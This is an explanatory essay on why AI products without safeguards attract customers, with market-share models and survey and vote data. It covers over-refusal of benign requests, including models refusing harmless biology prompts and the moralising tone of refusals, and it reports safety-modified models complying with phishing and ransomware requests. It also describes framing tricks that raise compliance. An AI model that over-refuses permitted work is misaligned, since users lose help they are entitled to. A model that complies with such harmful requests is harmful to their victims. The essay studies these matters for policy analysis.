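# When missing safeguards become a selling point for AI models

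## What counts as a missing safeguard, and how models are released

Most AI models in wide use have safeguards, features that limit harmful use, and some competing products attract customers because they lack one. For example, ChatGPT typically declines to write a phishing email, which tricks its reader into clicking a malicious link or paying a fake invoice, because of OpenAI's usage policies. When the security company Certo asked for one from an "unrestricted" chatbot that costs $18 a month, the chatbot wrote a polished draft within seconds, according to KnowBe4's *New Unrestricted AI Tool Can Assist in Cybercrime*. Certo also asked the same chatbot for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The chatbot attached a warning about ethical use but still supplied the program, according to Certo's *Unleashed AI*.

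Certo is a security vendor, and a handful of requests to one product is weak evidence, but a larger test supports the same conclusion. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) ran 50 prompts on subjects such as election disinformation and criminal instruction through 20 altered, publicly downloadable models and five unaltered ones. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. Since even the unaltered models complied with some requests, "missing" is a matter of degree, and a product counts as permissive when it carries out requests that comparable products block.

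### The main safeguards and whom they protect

The most familiar safeguard is refusal, in which a model declines a request. A developer first trains a language model to predict text, then trains it further, often on human judgements of its answers, until it refuses certain kinds of request. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the NPR reporter Huo Jingnan describes "legions of workers" who instruct models when and how to refuse. This training changes the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine what it writes. Refusals protect different people depending on the request. Refusing to describe methods of self-harm protects the user, refusing to write a phishing email protects its recipient, and refusing to help with a bomb protects the public.

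Filters serve a similar purpose from outside the model. An input filter screens the request before the model receives it, and an output filter screens the answer before the user sees it. Since filters are separate programs, an operator can tighten them without retraining the model. They matter because models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes comply anyway. Tech Against Terrorism, directed by Adam Hadley, graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports that 57% of the responses were full refusals. Another 15% opened with a refusal or a warning and then gave the content anyway, much as the chatbot in Certo's ransomware test did. Each prompt was tried only once on each model, with no follow-up, so persistent users would probably get more.

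Consent checks are found mainly in tools that make or edit images, video and voices. They look for some sign that the person in a photograph or recording has agreed to its use, or block certain edits to pictures of real people. They protect someone who is not the customer and may never learn that the picture exists. Nudification tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a sexualised image, usually without consent, lack this check. Age checks come in two kinds. One checks the user's age to protect children from adult material, and the other blocks sexual images of anyone who looks underage to protect the child in the picture. Image generators without the second kind have been used to make synthetic child sexual abuse material. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that altered versions of downloadable image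 generators have become the most common tools for making it.

A provenance mark is a visible label, metadata record or hidden watermark showing that AI made a piece of content. It helps people who come across the content later and anyone depicted in a fake, but it doesn't stop anyone from making the content.

Safeguards therefore often protect someone other than the customer. Some refusals and age checks serve the user, but nearly all the benefit of a consent check or a provenance mark goes to people who had no part in choosing the product.

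### Hosted and open-weight release

How a developer releases a model determines who controls its safeguards afterwards. A hosted model runs on its operator's computers, and customers use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The operator can monitor requests, change the model or shut it down. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluation then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. The operator of a hosted model can also act against particular users. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes operations, from scams to conventional weapons development, that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The report is the company's own account and can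 cover only the misuse it noticed.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer publishes, so anyone can download, run and alter it. The smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, is a file of about 13 gigabytes and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Once downloaded, it needs no internet connection, and OpenAI cannot see what people ask it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that after release, determined attackers could train the models further to get around their refusals, and that OpenAI could neither add protections nor revoke access.

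Casper and colleagues compare this release with the GPT-4o episode. The larger gpt-oss model had over three million monthly downloads from Hugging Face, the best-known host (a site for downloading models). If OpenAI had found a dangerous flaw, it could have made the model harder to get by taking the file down, but it would have had no reliable way to reach the copies already on other people's machines.

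The two forms of release overlap in practice. A company can download an open-weight model, run it on its own servers and sell access to it as a hosted product. It can filter or withdraw its own copy, but not anyone else's. Hosted access may be the only practical way to use the biggest models. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for home hardware. Hadley calls its size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", since anyone with enough computing power could serve an altered version to the public. Such services were rare in October 2025, when Sokhansanj looked through a large marketplace of hosted models and found only one altered model of this kind among the 529 on offer.

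Open weights let outside researchers study a model closely and let organisations keep their data on their own machines, but a mistake in the safeguards is permanent. None of this is a case against open release, and neither Hadley nor Casper and colleagues make one.

### Four ways a safeguard can be missing

Sometimes a safeguard is missing because nobody built it. A model that has had only its initial training on text has almost no trained refusal, and an image generator may never have had a provenance mark. *AI’s Criminal Underground Revealed*, a summary of research by Zilong Lin and colleagues at Indiana University Bloomington, describes criminal services for writing malicious code and phishing emails. Their providers relied partly on models that nobody had tuned to human preferences, or that ran without filters.

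In other cases the seller removes the safeguards. A start-up in Palo Alto advertises AI that "doesn't say no". Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that at the end of August 2026 the company launched a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with its refusals largely removed. Despite the slogan, a spokesperson said that the product still will not generate text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm. This suggests that the seller thinks some limits are worth keeping even in a market where their absence attracts customers.

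A developer can also leave safeguards to the user. The gpt-oss models come with trained refusal, but the weights don't include the other protections around OpenAI's hosted products. OpenAI tells developers and businesses that in some contexts they will need to add their own safeguards to match those protections. Publishing a filter with the weights helps users who want one, but as Casper and colleagues point out, anyone who has the model can trivially disable it. Because not everyone will add safeguards, the same release may be well protected in one company's customer service and have no added protection on a private laptop.

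Finally, someone with no connection to the developer may remove the safeguard after release. University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that a team led by the university and FAR.AI, a non-profit security research group, tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and could tamper with every one despite its built-in protections. People also do this outside laboratories. Two of the 27 models in Hadley's test were versions that third parties had altered and put on mainstream hosts, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the harmful requests.

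A single product can fit more than one of these descriptions. The Palo Alto start-up is both an outsider that stripped Z.ai's model after release and a seller that chose what to switch off for its own customers. The distinction is still useful because it shows who could repair the gap. A developer can build the safeguard into its next model, a seller can switch it back on, and a business that runs an open-weight model can install a filter, but nobody can repair the altered copies already on private computers.

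### Altered models and trick prompts

A safety-modified model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it refuses less. People often confuse it with a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets an unaltered model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Jailbreaks can be elaborate, such as the harmful requests posed as poems that WYSU's report mentions, but a simple lie about one's purpose can also be effective. In Hadley's test, compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the stated purpose of a request changed from causing harm to doing research, with the technical content unchanged.

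Someone using a jailbreak has to find wording that works, and the operator of a hosted model may block that wording the following week. With a safety-modified model, someone else has already modified the model permanently, so the user can just ask. Sokhansanj therefore made 47 of the 50 test prompts simple requests with no trickery.

Public discussion confuses jailbreaking with safety modification. In April 2026 NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, showed members of the US Congress what it called "jailbroken" AI, and the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) repeats the word. But the reporter Nickel explains in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI* that the models had lost their built-in safeguards, so they were safety-modified and no clever prompt was necessary.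 The confusion matters for policy because better defences against trick prompts would do nothing about a model whose refusals somebody has already removed.

One congressman said afterwards that the models "gave answers to all of those things", including how to make a nuclear bomb. His account is evidence that the models were willing to answer, but it doesn't show whether the answers were any good. Hadley treats the two separately and counts a response as dangerous help only if it takes someone further than ordinary public sources would, which excludes confident nonsense.

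Safety-modified models do not comply with every request either. They averaged 80.0% compliance in Sokhansanj's test, and the other 20% includes garbled output and technical errors as well as refusals.

### What "uncensored" can mean

Sellers usually call a safety-modified model "uncensored", but the word can mean that quite different safeguards are missing. Alby, a service that charges per request for access to open models, promises "No refusals, no lectures" and offers help with dark fiction, security research and questions that a safety filter would block. A novelist whose murder scene a chatbot keeps refusing to write will welcome this, but somebody who wants working malware can also read it as an offer to help.

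The novelist is complaining about over-blocking, the refusal of harmless requests, which is a real fault that researchers can measure. XSTest, a standard set of prompts, contains 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones in similar language, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes running these prompts through a small model with no refusal training. When the researchers started its reply with an apology, the model refused safe and unsafe requests alike. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't prove that a safeguard is good, because a good safeguard has to distinguish between the two. Commercial products also over-block. Wright reports that after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused benign requests that touched on cybersecurity or biology.

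Political censorship is a separate category. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) defines it as refusal with political or institutional dimensions, which keeps a model's output in line with laws, policies and regulations. It affects models from more than one country. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) covers a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders around the world. Censorship can also be hard to spot. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) describe a Chinese model that answered a sensitive question with the government's line instead of declining.

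The remaining category is safety limits proper, such as refusing to write malware or plan an attack. Not everyone accepts that these are separate from censorship. The developer of a popular tool for removing refusals told NPR that a "very small set of entities", meaning the big AI companies, decides what is acceptable. On that view, a safety limit is another form of censorship. This view has some merit at the margins. Read literally, the definition of censorship in terms of laws and policies would also cover refusing to produce child abuse material, which is illegal too. Some research measures also mix the categories. Sokhansanj drew some of the "unsafe" prompts from concerns in Chinese regulations on generative AI and others from the EU's AI Act.

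Political censorship and safety limits are still different categories, even if the border between them is blurred, and one kind of refusal can be removed without the other. García-Ferrero and colleagues almost completely removed a large Chinese model's refusals on politically sensitive topics, while the model continued to refuse harmful requests in a standard safety test. A seller who objected only to political censorship could aim for a product like that, whereas one that offers "no refusals" is also selling the removal of safety limits.

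## Why leaving out a safeguard can win customers

When one chatbot refuses a request, the customer can take it to another. Economists often study such choices with a discrete choice model, which converts each product's appeal into a market share. Even a simple model shows how a weaker AI product can gain customers by refusing less, and it helps to work out when that gain is worth the risk to the seller.

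### A simple model of customer choice

Suppose that a provider's appeal, V, depends on how good its answers are and how often it refuses:

V = quality − (refusal rate × cost of being refused)

The cost of being refused is how much a refusal puts the customer off, on the same scale as quality. Each provider's share of requests is then:

share = exp(V) ÷ (sum of exp(V) over all providers)

Here exp(V) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power V. The shares add up to 100%, and the less appealing product still gets some customers because tastes differ. With two providers, a customer is about 2.7 times as likely to choose the one whose V is one point higher.

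In an example with two providers, the strict one has quality 2 and the permissive one has quality 1. Neither refuses ordinary requests, such as help with a spreadsheet, so the permissive provider gets exp(1) ÷ (exp(1) + exp(2)), or 27% of them. The strict provider refuses 80% of risky requests, with a penalty of 3 for refusing, so its appeal on those requests drops to 2 − (0.8 × 3) = −0.4. The permissive provider's appeal stays at 1, and it now gets 80% of them. If a tenth of all requests are risky, the permissive provider's total share rises by 5.3 percentage points, from 27% to 32%, although its answers are no better than before.

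The gain disappears if both providers follow the same refusal rule. If both refuse 80% of risky requests, each loses 2.4 points of appeal, so the gap between them returns to one point and the permissive provider's share falls back to 27%. Its share is also 27% if neither provider refuses anything.

These numbers are invented, but the refusal rate is close to that of the unaltered models in Sokhansanj's test. If the permissive provider failed on 20% of risky requests, as the altered models did in that test, its gain would be 4.2 points instead of 5.3.

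The fraction of requests that are risky matters more. If it is one in a hundred, the permissive provider gains only half a point. If the whole market is requests that mainstream products block, as with nudification tools, it gains 53 points. The formula also works for provenance marks, with the share of outputs that carry a mark replacing the refusal rate, and how much the buyer minds the mark replacing the cost term.

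The example assumes that people choose a provider separately for each request. This is a reasonable simplification, at least for businesses, because apps often use several models at the same time, as Benzel and Fradkin discuss on their podcast in *One LLM to Rule Them All*. A company could keep the strict provider for most of its work and send only the blocked requests elsewhere.

### Why weaker providers gain more

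Suppose now that both providers start out refusing 80% of risky requests, and that either can stop. The weaker provider's total share in each case is:

| | Stronger provider refuses | Stronger provider stops refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker provider refuses | 26.9% | 24.5% |
| Weaker provider stops refusing | 32.2% | 26.9% |

The weaker provider gains 5.3 points if it is the first to stop refusing risky requests. The stronger provider would gain only 2.4 points by going first, because it already had most of those requests. Each does better by stopping, whatever the other does, but if both stop, they end up with the shares they started with and no refusals. If stopping also exposes them to some legal risk, both are worse off than before, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

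*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, includes a story in which two AI companies negotiate an informal standard for preventing abuse. If one enforces it while the other quietly loosens its safeguards, "most high-paying borderline and malicious users" move to the company with looser safeguards. The story is fictional, so it illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it.

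The stronger provider may be less willing to leave out a safeguard because it has more to lose. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) build a theory of market entry on this idea in *Safety vs. Performance*. An established company attracts more attention from the public and regulators than a newcomer, so it must meet a stricter safety target to protect its reputation. In their theory, each company divides its training data between examples that teach performance and examples that teach safety. These goals partly conflict, so the stricter target limits the performance of the established company's product. They prove that a newcomer with a looser target can match that performance with a limited amount of data, even if the established company has an unlimited amount.

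The newcomer's advantage shrinks quickly as the two safety targets get closer. With settings based on language models, halving the gap between the targets multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about eight, rising to about fifteen once the gap is smaller. The proofs concern linear regression, a much simpler technique than the one behind chatbots, so the exact multiples may not apply to chatbots.

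Some experimental evidence also suggests that people who are behind take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a race in which unsafe development offered speed and a chance to catch up. Those who were behind were more likely to choose it, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. A laboratory game differs greatly from a software market, but the result is consistent with the table.

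### Evidence from votes and chat logs

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, estimate a discrete choice model on data from LMArena, a website where users write a prompt, see answers from two language models and pick the one they prefer. Their model also covers whether users write risky prompts, whereas the example above fixes the share of risky prompts at a tenth.

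They find that proprietary models give better answers and have larger market shares than open-source ones, but refuse more. Their refusals leave room for lower-quality open-source models to compete for risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same moderation policy, the market could become more concentrated, which would benefit the proprietary models. Concentration also rises in the two-provider example. The sum of the squared market shares, a common measure of concentration that equals 1 for a monopoly, is 0.56 when only the strict provider refuses and 0.61 when both follow the same rule.

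A uniform safety rule could therefore conflict with competition policy. How much this matters depends on what the risky prompts are. If they are mostly requests for murder scenes in novels, customers lose a useful alternative, but few people would want to protect competition in writing malware. LMArena's users pay nothing, so their votes are better evidence of which answers people like than of what they would buy.

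Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, uses chat logs to measure what people do after a refusal, which votes don't show. Because language models choose their words partly at random, the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Comparing what users do next in each case gives an estimate of the refusal's effect. Kireyev had enough data for 13 combinations of a model and a group of users. In seven of them, a refusal lowered by 3 to 17 percentage points the chance that the user would send another message. In the other six, there was no clear effect.

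Simple comparisons can badly exaggerate how much refusals drive users away. Users of Koala-13b were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the difference shrank to 3 points once Kireyev adjusted for the content of the prompts, because people who write risky prompts tend to leave early anyway. The effect also varies between groups of users. A refusal by GPT-4o made users 7.6 points less likely to continue in general traffic and 2.9 points less likely in a sample with more risky prompts. In one group using GPT-3.5-turbo, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the request, so these users didn't immediately leave for a rival. The models are old, and the logs come from research-related sites whose users are often enthusiasts or testers.

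Using a refusal penalty of 3 for everyone is therefore a simplification, and 3 is probably too high. Kireyev notes that in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025), ethical refusals cut a model's win rate from 36% to 8%. That drop corresponds to a penalty of about 1.9, which would reduce the permissive provider's gain to a little over 3.5 points. A strict provider may also be able to lower the penalty without refusing less. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng et al., 2025) argues that thoughtful refusals can keep users engaged. If better wording halved the penalty to 1.5, the permissive provider's gain would fall from 5.3 points to 2.8.

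### When the gain is worth the risk

Extra customers are only worth having if they bring in more than they cost. Leaving out a safeguard pays when:

margin × market size × share gained > (chance of being held to account × damages) + losses imposed by gatekeepers

The margin is the profit per customer. Gatekeepers are private firms that a seller depends on, such as hosts, app stores and payment firms. They can cause losses by cutting the seller off.

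Suppose the market has a million users, the margin is $20 per user, and the seller gains 5.3 percentage points of market share. This treats a share of requests as a share of customers. The benefit is then about $1.07 million. If damages would be $10 million and gatekeepers do nothing, the threat deters the seller only when the chance of having to pay is above about 11%. If gatekeepers would also cost the seller $500,000, a chance of about 6% is enough. With the lower cost of refusal implied by Pasch's figures, the benefit falls to roughly $700,000 and the threshold without gatekeepers falls to 7%.

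A fixed penalty deters less as the market grows. With ten million users, the benefit is $10.7 million, so a seller would still gain even if it were certain to pay the $10 million penalty. Damages that rise with the number of victims would avoid this problem.

Small sellers are also hard to deter, but because they have little to lose. In a market of 10,000 users, the benefit of leaving out the safeguard is only about $10,700, so a 0.11% chance of losing $10 million should deter a seller. But a seller with $50,000 can't lose more than that, so the chance has to be about 21%. The condition also leaves out what a seller saves by not building or running the safeguard, so omission is a little more attractive than these figures suggest.

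### Uploaders who earn nothing

A company can give away a model's weights and still make money. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models and charges businesses for hosting and running them. But someone who uploads a safety-modified model for free, with no service attached, makes no money from it. Their reward may be attention, a high download count, status among other users or the satisfaction of acting on a belief that AI companies have too much control.

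The condition still applies if the value of that reward replaces the profit. Suppose the attention is worth $500 to an uploader who could pay at most $20,000 in damages. A 2.5% chance of having to pay would be enough to deter them, so in principle an unpaid uploader is easier to deter than the company with a million potential customers. But a 2.5% chance is hard to reach, because an uploader can use a pseudonym and there are no payments to trace. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes the related point that liability gives commercial actors an incentive to be careful but leaves non-commercial misuse unaddressed.

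Deterrence also has to work on nearly everyone. Suppose that 100 people have the skill to alter a particular model and that the law has a 95% chance of deterring each of them. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one uploads an altered version is more than 99%, and after that anyone can copy it. Deterring 95% of the companies that might sell hosted access would achieve much more, because each company has to keep its service running to keep its customers.

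### Harm to strangers and the customers others turn away

The profit condition includes harm to victims only if the seller might have to pay for it. When someone uses an $18 chatbot subscription to write a phishing email, a victim who pays a fake invoice may lose thousands of dollars, but that loss affects neither the subscription's price nor the customer's decision to buy it. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit to someone outside the transaction. A missing consent check also creates an externality, because the harm falls on the person in the photograph.

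Theories of races between AI developers also involve externalities, but the developers are usually among the potential victims. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms advance under a common risk of disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but a high risk rules out racing. The seller of a phishing tool has no similar reason for restraint, because more successful phishing doesn't harm the seller and may attract customers.

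A permissive product also attracts a riskier mix of customers. In the first example, 10% of all requests are risky, but they make up about 25% of the permissive provider's traffic and only 3% of the strict provider's. This is adverse selection, a term from insurance, where a generous policy attracts the people most likely to claim. The real effect could be stronger, because people with clearly harmful requests are refused more often elsewhere and have more reason to switch.

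An insurer that attracts bad risks has to pay their claims, but when a permissive AI provider attracts harmful users, the harm falls on their victims unless someone holds the provider to account. If enforcement is possible, adverse selection gives the provider a reason to keep a few safeguards, because more harmful requests make it more likely to be sued or dropped by a payment firm. This may be part of the reason even the Palo Alto start-up with the "doesn't say no" slogan kept some limits.

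### When competition makes products safer

Competition can also push companies to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a market where one provider supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The main example is travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

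The provider first decides how much safety training to do and then bargains with each agency over the access fee. Each agency can add safety training of its own before competing for customers. Its cost for each unit it sells is:

cost = a + b ÷ (safety data)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is how much accidents add to it, and β is how quickly more data reduces accidents. Unless the provider has already done more, the agency brings the amount of safety data up to:

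safety data = (β × b × A ÷ λ)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

In this formula, λ is the price of one more piece of data, and A is how strongly the agency's profit depends on its costs. Competition affects A because an agency that lowers its costs also takes business from its rivals. With five agencies whose products are fairly similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), A is about 2.3 times as large as it would be if they chose investments to maximise their joint profit. If β is 1, each agency then invests about 1.5 times as much in safety as would be best for the group.

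The comparison is with what would be most profitable for the whole industry, so it doesn't follow that more competition always means more safety. More rivals also reduce each agency's profits, which can lower total investment. The provider may invest too little as well, because it recovers through access fees only part of the benefit that agencies get from its safety training. An agency that uses an open-weight model can still do its own safety training, but total investment is generally lower without the paid provider's contribution.

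Tsoy's market differs from the one for permissive products because Tsoy assumes that accidents cost the business money, which makes b positive. A customer who asks for a phishing email and gets one has no reason to complain, and the victim probably doesn't know which chatbot wrote it. If the seller bears none of the harm, b is zero, and the formula gives no investment in safety however strong the competition is. Tsoy also assumes that more safety training doesn't make the product less useful. But safety training does make a product less useful to customers who are paying for one that doesn't refuse, so competition for those customers pushes sellers towards less safety.

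Fines for accidents would raise b. Tsoy finds that they increase investment, but they also reduce profits and may discourage businesses from using AI. Moving part of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider wouldn't help, because the provider would recover the money through higher fees. Sellers of permissive products would need to face a new cost.

### How weak rules can backfire

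A government could instead require a minimum level of safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a low minimum can make products less safe if it applies only to the companies that adapt AI for particular uses. In their theory, a general-purpose developer first makes a model safe to some level, at its own expense. An adapting company then decides how much safer to make it, and the two share the revenue.

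In the paper's simplest example, the final safety level without regulation is 0.5. If the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25. If the law then requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49, the developer can stop investing altogether, because it knows the specialist has to comply anyway. The developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. The specialist does all the work and its profit falls from about 0.19 to almost nothing, which is still enough to keep it in the market. The final product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

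The drop from 0.5 to 0.49 is small, but Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version of their theory, for every split of the revenue that gives both sides something, some weak rule backfires. Minimums for both companies can raise safety instead. When the developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist has to reach 1, safety doubles and both make more profit than without regulation. Each wanted the other to invest more, and the law commits both to doing so, which they couldn't manage by themselves.

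Tsoy doesn't find the backfiring effect. In Tsoy's theory, a minimum below what businesses would choose anyway changes nothing, and a higher one raises investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using simplified costs and not directly modelling competition between the downstream businesses. Their simple example also assumes that safer products earn more revenue, so it doesn't describe a market where customers pay for the lack of a safeguard.

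A partial rule can backfire in that kind of market too, for a different reason. In the two-provider example, when only the strict provider refuses risky requests, one provider or the other still answers 84% of them. If a new rule made the strict provider refuse 95% of them instead of 80%, the share answered would rise to 87%, because more users would go straight to the permissive provider. If both providers refused 80%, the share answered would be 20%. The example exaggerates the effect by assuming that everyone knows about the permissive provider and that nobody gives up after a refusal. But the more easily users can switch, the less a rule that binds only some providers will achieve.

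## Demand for text models that do not refuse

The most precise evidence that people dislike refusals comes from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. Pasch analysed 49,938 of its comparisons between two models' answers, leaving out longer conversations so that each vote concerned a single pair of answers. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted all the answers into five types, including ethical refusals, technical refusals and disclaimers. An ethical refusal cites safety, law or propriety. A technical refusal cites something the model can't do, such as look up today's gold price. A disclaimer raises one of these concerns but attempts the task anyway. On answers held back from training, the classifier matched the hand labels 88% of the time.

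| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Win rate overall | Win rate against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 4% |

Normal answers win only 36% of the time because many votes are ties. A model's chance of being preferred drops by 28 percentage points when it refuses on ethical grounds and by 20 when it refuses for technical reasons. After Pasch adjusted for the models involved and the length of their answers, the drops were about 37 and 21 points, so weak models refusing more often can't explain them. Pasch suggests that ethical refusals come across as moralising, but the votes don't record anyone's reasons.

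Voters penalize refusals less when the request is plainly harmful. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as violence and hate speech. Ethical refusals won 11% of comparisons when the tool flagged the prompt and 7% when it didn't. They won 15% when the request was about illegal activity, so even there few voters preferred the refusal. About 70% of ethical refusals answered prompts that the tool did not flag, such as requests for light-hearted jokes or for help cheating in a video game. The tool will have missed some harmful prompts, but refusals of harmless requests probably account for much of the annoyance.

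Refusals make up only 2.7% of answers, so the 37-point penalty lowers the average model's overall win rate by about one percentage point. The market-share example in the previous section assumed that a tenth of requests were risky. If models refuse 80% of risky requests, Pasch's figures imply that about 3% of requests are risky, which would reduce the permissive provider's gain from 5.3 points to less than 2. Chatbot Arena's users chose to take part and may not be typical, so the share of risky requests in ordinary use could be higher or lower.

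### Whether better refusals would satisfy users

In Pasch's data, ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 points higher, perhaps because longer refusals give reasons or suggest alternatives.

Zheng and colleagues tested how people rate different forms of refusal. They gave each of 480 participants in the United States eight requests to a chatbot, each with an innocent or a harmful motive. For example, one participant might want classic jokes for a coffee-table book, and another might want to use the same jokes against a group of people. The participants then rated prepared answers, which ranged from a flat "I can't answer that" to full compliance.

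Among the alternatives to full compliance, users responded best to partial compliance, in which the model gives general information on the topic but no usable detail, and never openly refuses. It lowered ratings such as helpfulness and willingness to use the chatbot again by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Yet the nine language models that Zheng and colleagues examined rarely responded this way. Reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked partial compliance last among the types of refusal.

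Participants still liked full compliance best, whatever their motive. Better refusals might therefore keep some frustrated customers from leaving, but they won't satisfy someone who needs the missing content. Partial compliance also has a drawback that these ratings may not reflect, because when an answer is deliberately vague, users may not realize the model is withholding something. Since the participants were playing a role, people with real harmful motives might react differently.

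### How refusals have changed

The models in Pasch's data are several generations old, and mainstream models now refuse less in many areas. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares successive releases and finds substantially fewer refusals in the newer GPT and Claude models, though slightly more in the newer Qwen model. *HealMed* (2026) asked models open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time, and the later GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the time.

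Refusals are still common in fields where misuse could be catastrophic. *RefusalBench* (2026) covers biological research and includes only 12 benign prompts, each tried five times. In the baseline version, Claude Opus 4.7 refused these 91.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them 41.7% of the time. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused fewer than 1% of all the prompts in that version, but about a third under one of the four other framings. A biologist whose harmless question Claude declines may therefore be able to use another mainstream developer's model and not need a safety-modified one.

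The tone of refusals has changed too. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that from GPT-4o to GPT-5.3, OpenAI's refusals became less apologetic and more often judged the request or redirected the user. Claude 3 Opus, the earliest Anthropic model in the study, already gave judgemental refusals. If Pasch is right that people dislike moralising, each refusal may annoy users as much as before, even though they see fewer refusals. Nobody appears to have repeated Pasch's measurement on current models.

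### What the download counts measure

Downloads come somewhat closer than votes to showing how many people use permissive models. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for names, tags and descriptions containing words such as "uncensored". The search found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, and most of the repositories held a single model. By September 2025 the repositories had 43.1 million tracked downloads in total, compared with 38.4 million for one ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made up about 0.4% of the more than two million models on Hugging Face at the time.

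Hugging Face publishes a download total for each repository but doesn't say how many different people contributed to it. Someone who runs a model on a fresh rented server each day may download it each time, so one person can account for hundreds of downloads. But a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Many people presumably download a model out of curiosity and never use it again. The combined total also leaves out 837 repositories with no available count, along with copies that people got from other sites.

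The total also depends on what counts as "uncensored". Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which may have brought in models that nobody altered to refuse less, and the search missed altered models whose names didn't indicate the change. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition and identified 11,598 uncensored models. Its list includes models that never had safety training, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had over 19 million downloads. Developers use that model as a general starting point for their own, so most of its downloads aren't evidence of demand for models that do not refuse.

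The altered models mostly behave as their names suggest, averaging 80.0% compliance in Sokhansanj's test. An earlier preprint of the study reported 74.1%, still far above the rate for unaltered models. The increase was especially large for requests such as phishing scripts, from almost nothing to more than 75%. Compliance rose least for requests for biased content, possibly because the people who alter models care less about removing those refusals.

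### Fiction, role-play and companionship

Role-play is the largest recorded use of open-weight models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied traffic on OpenRouter, the marketplace where Sokhansanj found one altered model among 529. It measured use in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens. Role-play made up about 52% of open-weight tokens, and programming 15–20%. Across all models, open and proprietary, nearly 60% of role-play tokens were classified as role-playing games, 15.6% as resources for writers and 15.4% as adult content.

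Much role-play use doesn't depend on a missing safeguard. Proprietary models still handled 42% of role-play traffic late in 2025, down from about 70% in May. Aubakirova and colleagues think lighter content filters partly explain the appeal of open models, but they also mention lower cost and easier customisation, and traffic data can't separate these reasons. Since OpenRouter offered almost no safety-modified models, most of its role-play users were probably content with ordinary open-weight ones.

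The figures are rough. The categories come from about 0.25% of prompts, all from customers who agreed to share data in return for a discount, and mostly leave out prompts that fitted no category. Counting tokens also gives more weight to someone who chats for hours than to someone who asks one question. Most importantly, OpenRouter has no record of people who run models at home, where safety-modified models matter most.

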